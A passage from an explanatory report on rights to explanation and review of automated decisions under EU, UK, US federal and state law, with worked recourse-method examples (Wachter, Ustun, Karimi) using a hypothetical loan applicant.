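In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded that the GDPR gave people only a limited right to information about how a system works in general. They noted that lawmakers had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble. They also noted that the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15(1)(h) also appears in Articles 13 and 14, which require controllers to inform people when collecting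 or obtaining their data. A controller cannot explain a decision it has not yet made, so they read the phrase as referring to the system in general.

Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. Someone contesting a decision needs to know something about that decision, and people can make an Article 15 request after the decision has been made.

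In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice largely took the second view, holding that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. But it based this right on Article 15(1)(h), which it interpreted using Article 22 and recital 71, so the sceptics were correct that Article 22 does not grant the right by itself.

The dispute is now about how specific to the person the explanation must be. A controller could argue that it need only describe its general procedure and list the data it used. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Court's emphasis on the result and on enabling people to contest it, but the Court did not say that a controller must reveal how much each feature counted. In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on 31 pages of draft guidance, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions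 to individuals* (2026). The draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure.

### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerns drivers who lost access to their accounts. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The case began in France, where a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of 171 drivers. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there.

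Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the Dutch authority, permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator CNIL, in *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions, in breach of Article 13. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

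Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, for which the authority has published no total.

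Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision. The outcome may depend partly on who is right about the permanent deactivations. Uber's defence of the temporary ones is weaker, since even a short suspension stops a driver's income from the platform. The fine will not compensate the drivers, even if it is upheld. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

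### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR remains unchanged as of early December 2026, but an amendment is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning the article into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A lender could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The PPC Land report on the Uber fine argues that the case would have looked different under that text.

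The member states' first compromise draft appeared to remove the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* mentions no change to Article 22 in that position, though it does not list every amendment. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February.

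The Commission also proposed letting controllers refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. That could affect anyone using Article 15 to prepare a challenge, as Uber's drivers did. According to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), a study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

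### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a separate right to ask for an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on output from a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many used for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits.

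Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the organization to explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. It applies even if an employee made the final decision, so it would help people whom Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. It does not give them a right to contest the decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right to an explanation.

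People may have to wait to use Article 86 of the AI Act, which was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment to the Act, also called the Digital Omnibus but separate from the GDPR proposal, delays some of the Act's requirements, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Article 86 is not one of the duties for high-risk systems, but it applies only if a system is high-risk, and the Commission's proposal for the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 before December 2027.

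### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps such as Uber. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person at the platform.

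A worker who asks for a review must get a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. This law comes closest to the six requirements of the EU laws described here because it combines reasons, a short deadline and a remedy, although it still lets the platform review its own decisions.

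Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. A driver in a country that missed the deadline may not yet be able to use these rights against a private platform, because directives generally bind private firms only through national legislation.

### The new British rules

Britain kept the GDPR in domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Organizations can now make significant decisions automatically in most cases if they provide safeguards, and they no longer have to fit one of the three EU exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. A decision counts as automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

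The UK's safeguards are more explicit than the EU's about explanation. Organizations must give people information about decisions made about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains these requirements in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), updated on March 31.

The information must concern the particular decision, so an organization cannot just repeat its general privacy notice. For a loan, the applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The ICO also tells organizations to say whether data from another organization influenced the decision. Ana would learn that missed payments had counted against her and that the record might have come from another organization,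 which she needs to know to trace the error. The guidance does not require the lender to tell her what different data would have changed the result.

A reviewer must be able to change the decision and should see all the data the system used, plus any new evidence from the applicant. Checking a random sample of decisions does not count as this kind of review, because the person affected has to be able to start it. The ICO also advises organizations to track the results of reviews, since frequent reversals may be a sign that the system is faulty.

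Organizations must respond within one month, but can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several requests. A driver in Britain could therefore go three months without income from an app before learning the result of a challenge. The EU directive gives platforms two weeks to respond.

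## What must American lenders, employers and other firms disclose and review?

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions comparable to Article 22 of the GDPR. Refused applicants rely mainly on two statutes that apply whether a person or a model made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending and, since an early amendment, has required lenders to give reasons for refusals. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets people see and correct the files that credit agencies and background-check companies keep on them. On January 1, 2027, Colorado and California will add rules specifically for automated decisions.

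### The reasons a lender must give

Regulation B implements the 1974 Act. A lender must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either lists the principal reasons or tells the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific, so a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

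The official interpretations of Regulation B set no fixed number of reasons that a lender must give, but advise that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender that uses a scoring system may list only features that the system scored, and may not leave out any that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see its connection to creditworthiness. The interpretations give the age of a car as an example.

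Lenders have some freedom in how they identify the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Part 1002*, which contains Regulation B and its interpretations, describes two acceptable methods and permits any other that gives substantially similar results. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. The principal reasons are the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the chosen average.

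Suppose Ana's lender had these averages. A negative shortfall means she did better than the average.

| Feature | Ana's points | Average, just qualified | Ana's shortfall | Average, all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +16 | +14 | −2 | +24 | 8 |
| Missed payments | −12 | −3 | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| Years in current job | +2 | +2 | 0 | +5 | 3 |
| Debt | −6 | −3 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
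| Score | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Missed payments are the main reason under both methods. If the lender lists a second reason, it will be debt if the lender compares Ana with people who just qualified, and income if it compares her with everyone. Both notices would be lawful. Neither method is designed to find a change that would get her approved, and clearing all her debt would not be enough.

If the lender used the first comparison, Ana's notice might read:

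> We cannot approve your application for a personal loan. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Missed payments
> 2. Amount of debt
>
> We based our decision partly on a report from Northfield Credit Reports (address and telephone number below). Northfield did not make this decision and cannot tell you the reasons for it. You can get a free copy of your report from Northfield if you ask within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete.

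A real notice would also include a standard statement about discrimination and name the lender's regulator. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the paragraph about Northfield, an invented agency. If the lender had relied on a credit score from Northfield, it would also have to give the score, its date, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them was the number of recent credit inquiries.

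Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how or why a feature counted against the applicant, so the lender can simply give "length of residence" as the reason, even if the problem was that the applicant had moved recently. The lender also need not reveal the feature values, weights or threshold it used, describe what different data would have changed the result, or offer an appeal.

Ana therefore cannot tell from the letter how many missed payments the lender counted or which creditors reported them. She also cannot check whether these two features hurt her most or whether the model predicts repayment well. But she can learn from the letter where the lender got its information, and her free report from Northfield will show both entries. This is more useful to someone with a mixed-up file than a third reason would be.

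### Models too complex to explain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders could not excuse vague reasons by saying their model was too complicated to explain. In 2023 it warned them against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form when the real one was not listed. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

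The withdrawal suggested to lenders that the bureau had become less interested in the issue, but the duties that the circulars had interpreted remain in force. Regulation B has no exception for complex models. Under the official interpretations, as of late August 2026, it was still not enough for a lender to tick the closest listed reason. For example, a lender that ignores references from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". Applicants can also sue under the 1974 Act without waiting for a regulator.

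In November 2025 the bureau also proposed changes to Regulation B's provisions on discouraging people from applying, special credit programs for disadvantaged groups, and disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. The proposed changes did not concern the statement of reasons.

### How to dispute the data behind a score

The Fair Credit Reporting Act contains the oldest American right to correct the data behind a score. Ana would use it like this:

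1. She gets her report and tells Northfield which entries are wrong. She should include evidence, such as the creditor's letter with someone else's date of birth on it. Northfield cannot charge her for the dispute.
2. Within five business days, Northfield passes the dispute and the relevant information to the creditor that reported the missed payments. Northfield can refuse to investigate a frivolous dispute, but must tell her why.
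3. The creditor investigates and reports back. Northfield has 30 days in total, or up to 45 if Ana sends more information during that time.
4. Northfield deletes or corrects any entry that turns out to be wrong or that it cannot verify.
5. Northfield sends her the result in writing within five business days of finishing, with a new copy of her report if anything changed.
6. If she wins, she can ask it to send the correction to anyone who received her report in the previous six months, or two years for employers. If she loses, she can add a short statement of her side to the file.

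The rule on unverifiable entries puts some of the burden of proof on the agency and the creditor, which helps people who cannot prove a negative. It helps Ana less if the check is hasty, because the creditor's records do show two missed payments by someone with her name. Such a check would confirm the entries without establishing whether they are hers. Ana can sue Northfield for failing to investigate properly. She can also sue the creditor, but only if she sent the dispute through the agency. Complaining to the creditor directly is allowed but does not give her that right.

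If Ana wins the dispute, the Act requires Northfield to correct its file, but it does not require the lender to reconsider, so she would have to apply again. She also cannot use this procedure to dispute the model's weights or the lender's threshold.

The Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers if they use reports from such agencies. Employers have an extra duty to give a person a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it. This is the closest private firms come to the advance notice that *Goldberg* requires of governments. An employer that scores applicants using only their own answers and its own records has no such duty, because no outside agency supplied a report.

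### Colorado's new act

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), became law on May 14, 2026, and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, but exempts many insurers and health-care organizations.

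The act applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The act still applies if an employee makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR may not.

The act is narrower than European law in other ways. It covers only jobs that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, and it exempts technology used for fraud prevention. A driver whom Uber treats as a contractor and suspends for suspected fraud would probably have no rights under the act.

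Decision-makers have to inform people at two points. Before using a system, they must give notice that they use one, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must send the person:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used
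- an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them

Lenders that already send a Regulation B notice can add this information to it instead of sending a separate letter. Decision-makers may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person they have done so.

The act does not require principal reasons. The state attorney general's office added that requirement in a draft it published in August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under the draft, a decision-maker that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons violates the act. This resembles the federal bureau's withdrawn 2022 circular but extends beyond lending. The draft requires little specificity, since it accepts "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficient answer. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*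 (2026), the graduate student Kerry Thornhill gives an example of a more usable explanation: an applicant who is told that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve can question the record, the rule or how the employer applied it.

### Correction and human review in Colorado

After an unfavourable decision, people can ask for their personal data and correct factual errors, but the act does not require firms to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Under the August draft, firms would have to include the person's score in the data they hand over. Ana would then see two missed payments and a score of 0.

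Objecting for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) warns in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. That is true of a model as simple as Ana's, which has four weights. Four applicants with sufficiently different files could compare their scores and solve for all of the weights. One applicant could not, and a model with hundreds of features or a more complicated structure would require far more data. The risk comes from collecting scores on a large scale, which a firm could limit while still showing Ana hers.

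People can also ask for human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence available, and may not simply defer to the system. The act does not define "commercially reasonable", so a firm could argue that reviews cost too much.

The August draft lists factors for deciding whether a review is reasonable, including the harm to the person, the firm's size and the cost of the review. The firm must prove that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, the draft presumes that review is reasonable. Two of its examples suggest that the extent of the review could depend on what is at stake. When a landlord will not renew a tenant's lease, the reviewer looks at new evidence about past rental violations. When a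 shopper is refused a store credit card, the reviewer need only check that the system worked and that the shopper's credit score was below the cut-off.

The store-card kind of review would not help Ana, because her lender's system worked as designed but used the wrong data. But the draft also lets people who correct their data ask the firm to decide again using the correction. With the two missed payments removed, Ana would qualify. The federal dispute procedure offers no similar right to a new decision. Running a model again costs almost nothing, so a lender would struggle to argue that a new decision is commercially unreasonable.

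Firms would have 45 days to complete a review and would have to suspend the decision in the meantime where possible. They could not use an automated system to help with the review.

### Who enforces the Colorado act

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. A person who never receives a notice, or whose request for review goes unanswered, cannot sue under the act, although they may still have recourse under other laws. If the attorney general thinks a firm can fix a violation, the firm generally gets 60 days to do so before facing a lawsuit. The attorney general can skip this grace period for knowing or repeated violations, and the grace period provision expires in 2030.

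The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law covering lenders, landlords and employers across a state. Since individuals also have no private right to sue under it, many of their complaints will probably go no further than the firm.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt the final rules by January 1. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026) reports that regulators first asked the public to choose between two tests for when a tool is covered. According to Crenshaw, the revised draft of October 6 presumes that a score influenced a decision if the score concerned the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Firms can rebut this presumption, for instance by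 showing that an employee independently reviewed substantial other information.

Crenshaw reasonably objects that an employee who agrees with the software may have reached the same conclusion independently. But someone has to bear the burden of proof on causation, and it should be the firm, which, unlike the applicant, knows what its employee read. Loomis faced the same difficulty as the applicant in Wisconsin.

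Businesses also want more time. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups at the October 26 hearing complained about the short time to comply and possible conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw wants at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

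The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act in April 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended. Colorado has since replaced that act, so it is unclear how far the case will affect the new one.

### California's rules

California's privacy agency has written its own rules on automated decisions, which firms must follow from January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act. California's rules give people more protection before a decision, including a chance to opt out, but cover fewer systems.

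| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Firms of any size, and nonprofits | Businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds |
| Systems covered | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that decide without human involvement |
| Notice before use | A public notice is enough | A detailed notice that explains how to opt out |
| Information about a decision | Sent within 30 days if the decision is unfavourable | Available on request |
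| Correction | Part of the act | A general privacy right, outside these rules |
| Human review | Where commercially reasonable | Required if the firm offers no opt-out, with exceptions |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Privacy agency and attorney general |

California's rules define human involvement as review by someone who understands the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A firm with such a reviewer is exempt from the rules, as it would be from Article 22 of the GDPR. In hiring, a firm also need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the system only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the system works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

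The California rules would do little for Ana even if her lender used no human reviewers. The state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, including much of an ordinary loan file.

A separate California law, SB 947, will apply to dismissals from July 2027. Until then, Californians whose employers use software to help decide to dismiss them will depend largely on the privacy agency's rules, which do not apply if a manager genuinely considered the case.

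### From preventing discrimination to reviewing individual cases

Colorado's 2024 act would have required firms to use reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating. Its replacement drops that duty, along with mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programs, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). The new act focuses on telling people about unfavourable decisions.

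The change is defensible. "Reasonable care" is a vague standard, and small firms might have spent heavily on assessments without knowing whether they had done enough. An assessment can also miss errors in a single file. If a lender's model treated every group equally, an impact assessment would not reveal Ana's problem, but access to her data and a new decision would solve it. Discrimination also remains illegal under other state laws. The new act divides liability between developers and the firms that use their systems according to fault, and generally voids contracts that shift liability for one party's discrimination to the other.

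Individual rights are a poor way to find discrimination. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 30% of equally creditworthy applicants from another. Each rejected applicant gets an accurate letter listing missed payments or debt, but no letter shows the difference in approval rates. Someone has to compare the groups to find it, and Colorado no longer requires firms to do that in advance. Proposals to weaken federal rules on disparate impact make this gap in the law more important.

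Colorado could have kept both preventive duties and individual rights. Its 2024 act imposed the duties and also gave people a statement of principal reasons, a right to correct data and, where technically feasible, an appeal with human review. The legislature then removed the duties and weakened the rights. It left principal reasons out of the text, and the attorney general is now trying to restore them by regulation.

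### Has federal law overridden the state rules?

Federal law had not overridden either state's rules by November 20, 2026, when Zweifel-Keegan described both as about to take effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot override a state statute. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

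The Fair Credit Reporting Act could provide grounds for such a ruling. It bars states from adding their own requirements on certain subjects, including the duties of firms that refuse someone because of a credit report. In October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a broad reading of that bar. A lender could therefore argue that Colorado cannot require extra disclosures in Ana's letter, because the lender refused her partly because of a report from Northfield. The argument would be weaker for an employer that used only its own data. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is less likely to override Colorado's requirements, because it generally leaves in place state laws that protect applicants better.

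## How do recourse methods work out what a person should change?

A lender that wants to tell refused applicants what would get them approved has to calculate the answer for each applicant. Recourse methods treat this as an optimization problem and search for the smallest or easiest change that would turn a refusal into an approval. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tests 27 such methods in one framework to check whether their main claims hold up. Three formulations cover most of the ideas behind these methods.

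### The nearest file that would pass

Wachter and colleagues start from a person's features, *x*, and look for altered features, *x′*, that are as close as possible to *x* but receive a chosen score, *y′*. If *f* is the model, the search is:

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is large when the altered file misses the target score. The second, *d*, is the distance between the original file and the altered one. The number *λ* sets how much a miss matters, and the computer keeps raising it until the score is close enough to the target. The search adjusts *x′* in small steps, using the technique that trains neural networks, so it works on models far more complicated than Ana's. It can get stuck on an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the method runs the search from several random starting points and keeps the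 best result.

They suggest this distance:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = sum over features *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for a feature and that feature's median. Dividing each difference by the feature's MAD puts dollars and years on a common scale, so a $10,000 difference counts for less where incomes vary a lot. Adding up the absolute differences, instead of squaring them first, tends to give answers that change only a few features, which makes them easier to understand.

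The choice of distance strongly affects which changes a method suggests. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With an unscaled squared distance, and race limited to its two recorded values, the search suggested an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With the distance above, it changed only the exam score and, for the two Black students, race. A suggested change to race is evidence that the prediction depended on it, but race may have affected a prediction even when the search leaves it unchanged.

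Suppose Ana's lender uses this distance and accepts any altered file that scores 10 or more. The MAD is $15,000 for income, two years for time in a job and $10,000 for debt. More than half of applicants have no missed payments, so the MAD for that feature is zero, and the lender has to pick a substitute to avoid dividing by zero. If it picks 0.5, the nearest file that passes has $25,000 more income, at a distance of 1.67. If it picks 2, the nearest has no missed payments, at a distance of 1. Whether Ana gets the answer that points to the mistake depends on a technical setting she will never hear about.

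The search also assumes that each feature can change while the others stay the same. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this, and defend it partly on the grounds that people can use the results to check their data for errors. The defence works for Ana's missed payments, since deleting a stranger's debts from her record would not change her income. It is weaker for actions she would take herself, which may change other features too.

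### The cheapest action a person can take

Ustun and colleagues replace the distance with a cost and consider only changes in *A(x)*, the set of actions open to the person:

minimize cost(*a*; *x*), subject to *f*(*x + a*) = approval and *a* in *A(x)*

For a linear model, such as the weighted sum that Ana's lender uses, they solve this exactly with an integer program. This is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The lender lists the possible changes to each actionable feature. Change *k* to feature *j* has size *a*ⱼₖ and cost *c*ⱼₖ, and the variable *v*ⱼₖ is 1 if the program selects that change and 0 if it does not. With *w*ⱼ as the feature's weight, the program is, in slightly condensed form:

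minimize the sum of *c*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼₖ, subject to

- the sum of *w*ⱼ*a*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼₖ is at least the number of points the person lacks
- the program selects at most one change for each feature

Ana lacks 10 points. Suppose raising her income by $10,000 takes 4 units of effort, staying in her job for another year takes 1, and repaying $10,000 of debt takes 1.5. She can wait at most two more years. Earning $25,000 more would take 10 units, while repaying all her debt and staying two more years would take 5. Both bring her score to exactly 10, so the program recommends the second. Time in the job and debt repayment each gain her two points per unit of effort, while income gains her only one, so the program changes the first two as much as possible before raising her income.

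The program can also prove that no allowed action works. If Ana could not raise her income and could wait only one year, she could gain at most 8 points, so the program would report that she has no recourse. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, the solver took under a tenth of a second to find the action requiring the least effort or prove that none existed. The search for the nearest file cannot prove this, because a failed search may have missed an answer. For nonlinear models, Ustun and colleagues suggest approximating the model near the person's file, which may find an action but cannot prove that none exists.

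A lender can run the program on a sample of applicants before it starts using a model. Ustun and colleagues did this with data on 30,000 credit card customers, adjusting a setting that makes a model use fewer features. The setting barely affected accuracy, but at its highest values some people had no recourse. For those who still had it, the median difficulty of the required changes nearly doubled. The researchers traced the problem to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested recording only recent defaults instead. Ana's lender could do the same with missed payments, so that old ones would eventually stop counting.

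The training data also affects how much a person must change. Another test compared a model trained on borrowers of all ages with one trained on the same data without anyone under 35. To win approval, the median young applicant had to move at least one feature by 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 percentiles under the second.

### Why methods offer several options

A lender does not know whether Ana's employer is about to close or whether she expects a promotion, so the change it rates as easiest may not be the easiest for her. Wachter and colleagues add that a single counterfactual may point to a correct fact that the person cannot change, even though a different change would have worked. They suggest offering the different answers that the search finds from its random starting points, but those answers may be similar.

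Ustun and colleagues generate options more systematically. After each solution, they add a rule that excludes the combination of features it used, and then solve the program again until no combination is left. Suppose the lender lists income in steps of $5,000, debt in steps of $10,000 and time in whole years. Ana then gets five options:

| Option | Cost |
|---|---|
| Repay $20,000 and stay two more years | 5 |
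| Repay $20,000, stay one more year and earn $5,000 more | 6 |
| Repay $20,000 and earn $10,000 more | 7 |
| Stay two more years and earn $15,000 more | 8 |
| Earn $25,000 more | 10 |

The first three options all require her to clear her debt, so plans that change different combinations of features can still be similar. If the lender can show only two options, the first and last would give her more of a choice than the first and second. A longer list also reveals more about the model, and the lender's freedom to choose which options to show raises other problems.

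Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose telling people which features are worth changing, without naming a target value. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of allowed changes to that feature alone that would bring approval. If Ana could raise her income by up to $50,000 in $5,000 steps, six of the ten possible raises would be enough, so income would score 0.6. Debt would score 0, even though the lender listed it as a principal reason for refusing her. Cheon and colleagues call such cases "reasons without recourse". But time in the job would also score 0, so Ana would not learn that her easiest option is to change both together. The paper recommends warning people about joint changes when no single feature is enough, but Ana would not get this warning because raising her income alone could be enough.

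### Who sets the costs and limits

Ana's costs are invented, but a real lender needs a way to set them. Ustun and colleagues base them on percentiles, which rank a person on each feature among the people the model will score. To audit a model, they set an action's cost to the largest percentile shift it requires in any one feature. To build a list of options, they use a logarithmic cost, which makes the same shift cost more near the top of the scale. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile halves the share of people ahead and costs about 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th costs about 0.11.

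By default, the method treats a one-percentile shift in any feature as equally difficult, but an expert can adjust this. Neither option involves asking the applicant. Percentiles also measure how common a value is, which can be a poor guide to how hard it is to reach. Many people have large savings balances, but that does not make it easy for Ana to build one up.

Small changes in cost can change the advice. If Ana needs a car soon and the cost of each year of waiting rises from 1 to more than 2, her lowest-cost option becomes repaying her debt and earning $10,000 more. A lender could ask applicants which changes they find hardest, or let them adjust the costs and run the program again.

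The limits on actions usually come from experts too. Cheon and colleagues turn plain statements about features into equations that a solver can use, where *v* is the change to a feature:

| Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| A person cannot choose to change their age | *v* = 0 |
| A feature can only increase | *v* ≥ 0 |
| Late payments must be a whole number from 0 to 12 | *x + v* is one of 0, 1, ..., 12 |
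| A person owns a home, rents or has another arrangement | exactly one of the three indicators equals 1 |
| Someone without a savings account has no savings balance | if the account indicator is 0, the balance is 0 |

Ustun and colleagues recommend loose limits, because tight ones could make the program report that a person has no recourse when they do. But with loose limits, the only recourse may be an unrealistic change, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million. An audit would show such a change as very difficult. A lender advising individuals has more reason to set strict limits, because people don't benefit from plans they can't carry out.

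### Actions with side effects

The survey by Karimi and colleagues separates two questions: what profile would have won the loan, and what actions would have produced that profile. Most methods answer only the first. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, tackle the second with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each feature, that gives the feature's value as a function of the features that cause it and a remainder for everything unrecorded. An action sets one or more features to new values, and the equations then update every feature that depends on them. The problem becomes:

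minimize cost(*A*; *x*), subject to *h*(*x\**) ≠ *h*(*x*), where *x\** = *F*ₐ(*F*⁻¹(*x*)) and *A* is feasible

Here *h* is the lender's decision and *x\** is the person's file after the set of actions *A*. *F*⁻¹ computes the remainders from the current file, and *F*ₐ computes *x\** from those remainders with the actions in place.

In the authors' example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. People in this example save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal remainder. The method tests a $10,000 raise in three steps:

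1. Abduction finds the applicant's remainder. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the remainder is $2,500.
2. Action sets the salary to $85,000.
3. Prediction recalculates the savings as 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, or $28,000.

The new total is $85,000 plus $140,000, which is exactly enough. A method that treated salary and savings as independent would have recommended a $25,000 raise or an extra $5,000 in savings. By the paper's measure, saving the extra $5,000 takes about twice as much effort as getting the $10,000 raise.

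Side effects can also make an action less useful. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by one unit, and an applicant whose income exceeds spending by only half a unit. Half a unit more income would be enough if spending stayed the same, but an applicant who spends a share *α* of any extra income needs 0.5/(1 − *α*) more. Someone who spends half of any raise therefore needs a raise of one unit, and someone who spends all of it can't qualify by earning more.

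Karimi and colleagues prove that advice based on the nearest file is guaranteed to work only if no other feature depends on the ones the person changes. They also compared their method with this older approach on 50 people whom a model had classed as bad risks in a German credit dataset. The actions the older approach recommended took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. These differences are theoretical, because the researchers fitted the causal equations to the data themselves and nobody carried out the advice.

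Ana's case shows how a side effect can ruin a plan. Suppose the lender tells her to earn $25,000 more, and she does it by changing jobs. Her years in the job fall to 0, she scores 8, and the lender refuses her again. Every option on her list that includes extra income would leave her two points short if the money came from a new job. Only repaying her debt and staying in her current job avoids the problem.

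An equation linking income to time in the job would not fix this, because a raise from her current employer would not reset her time in the job. The cause is changing jobs, which alters both features at once. Karimi and colleagues mention this example and leave such actions to later work. In the meantime, the lender could list "a raise" and "a new job" as separate actions, each with its own effects. The program would then show that a new job on its own has to pay $30,000 more, at a cost of 12.

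### When nobody knows the causal model

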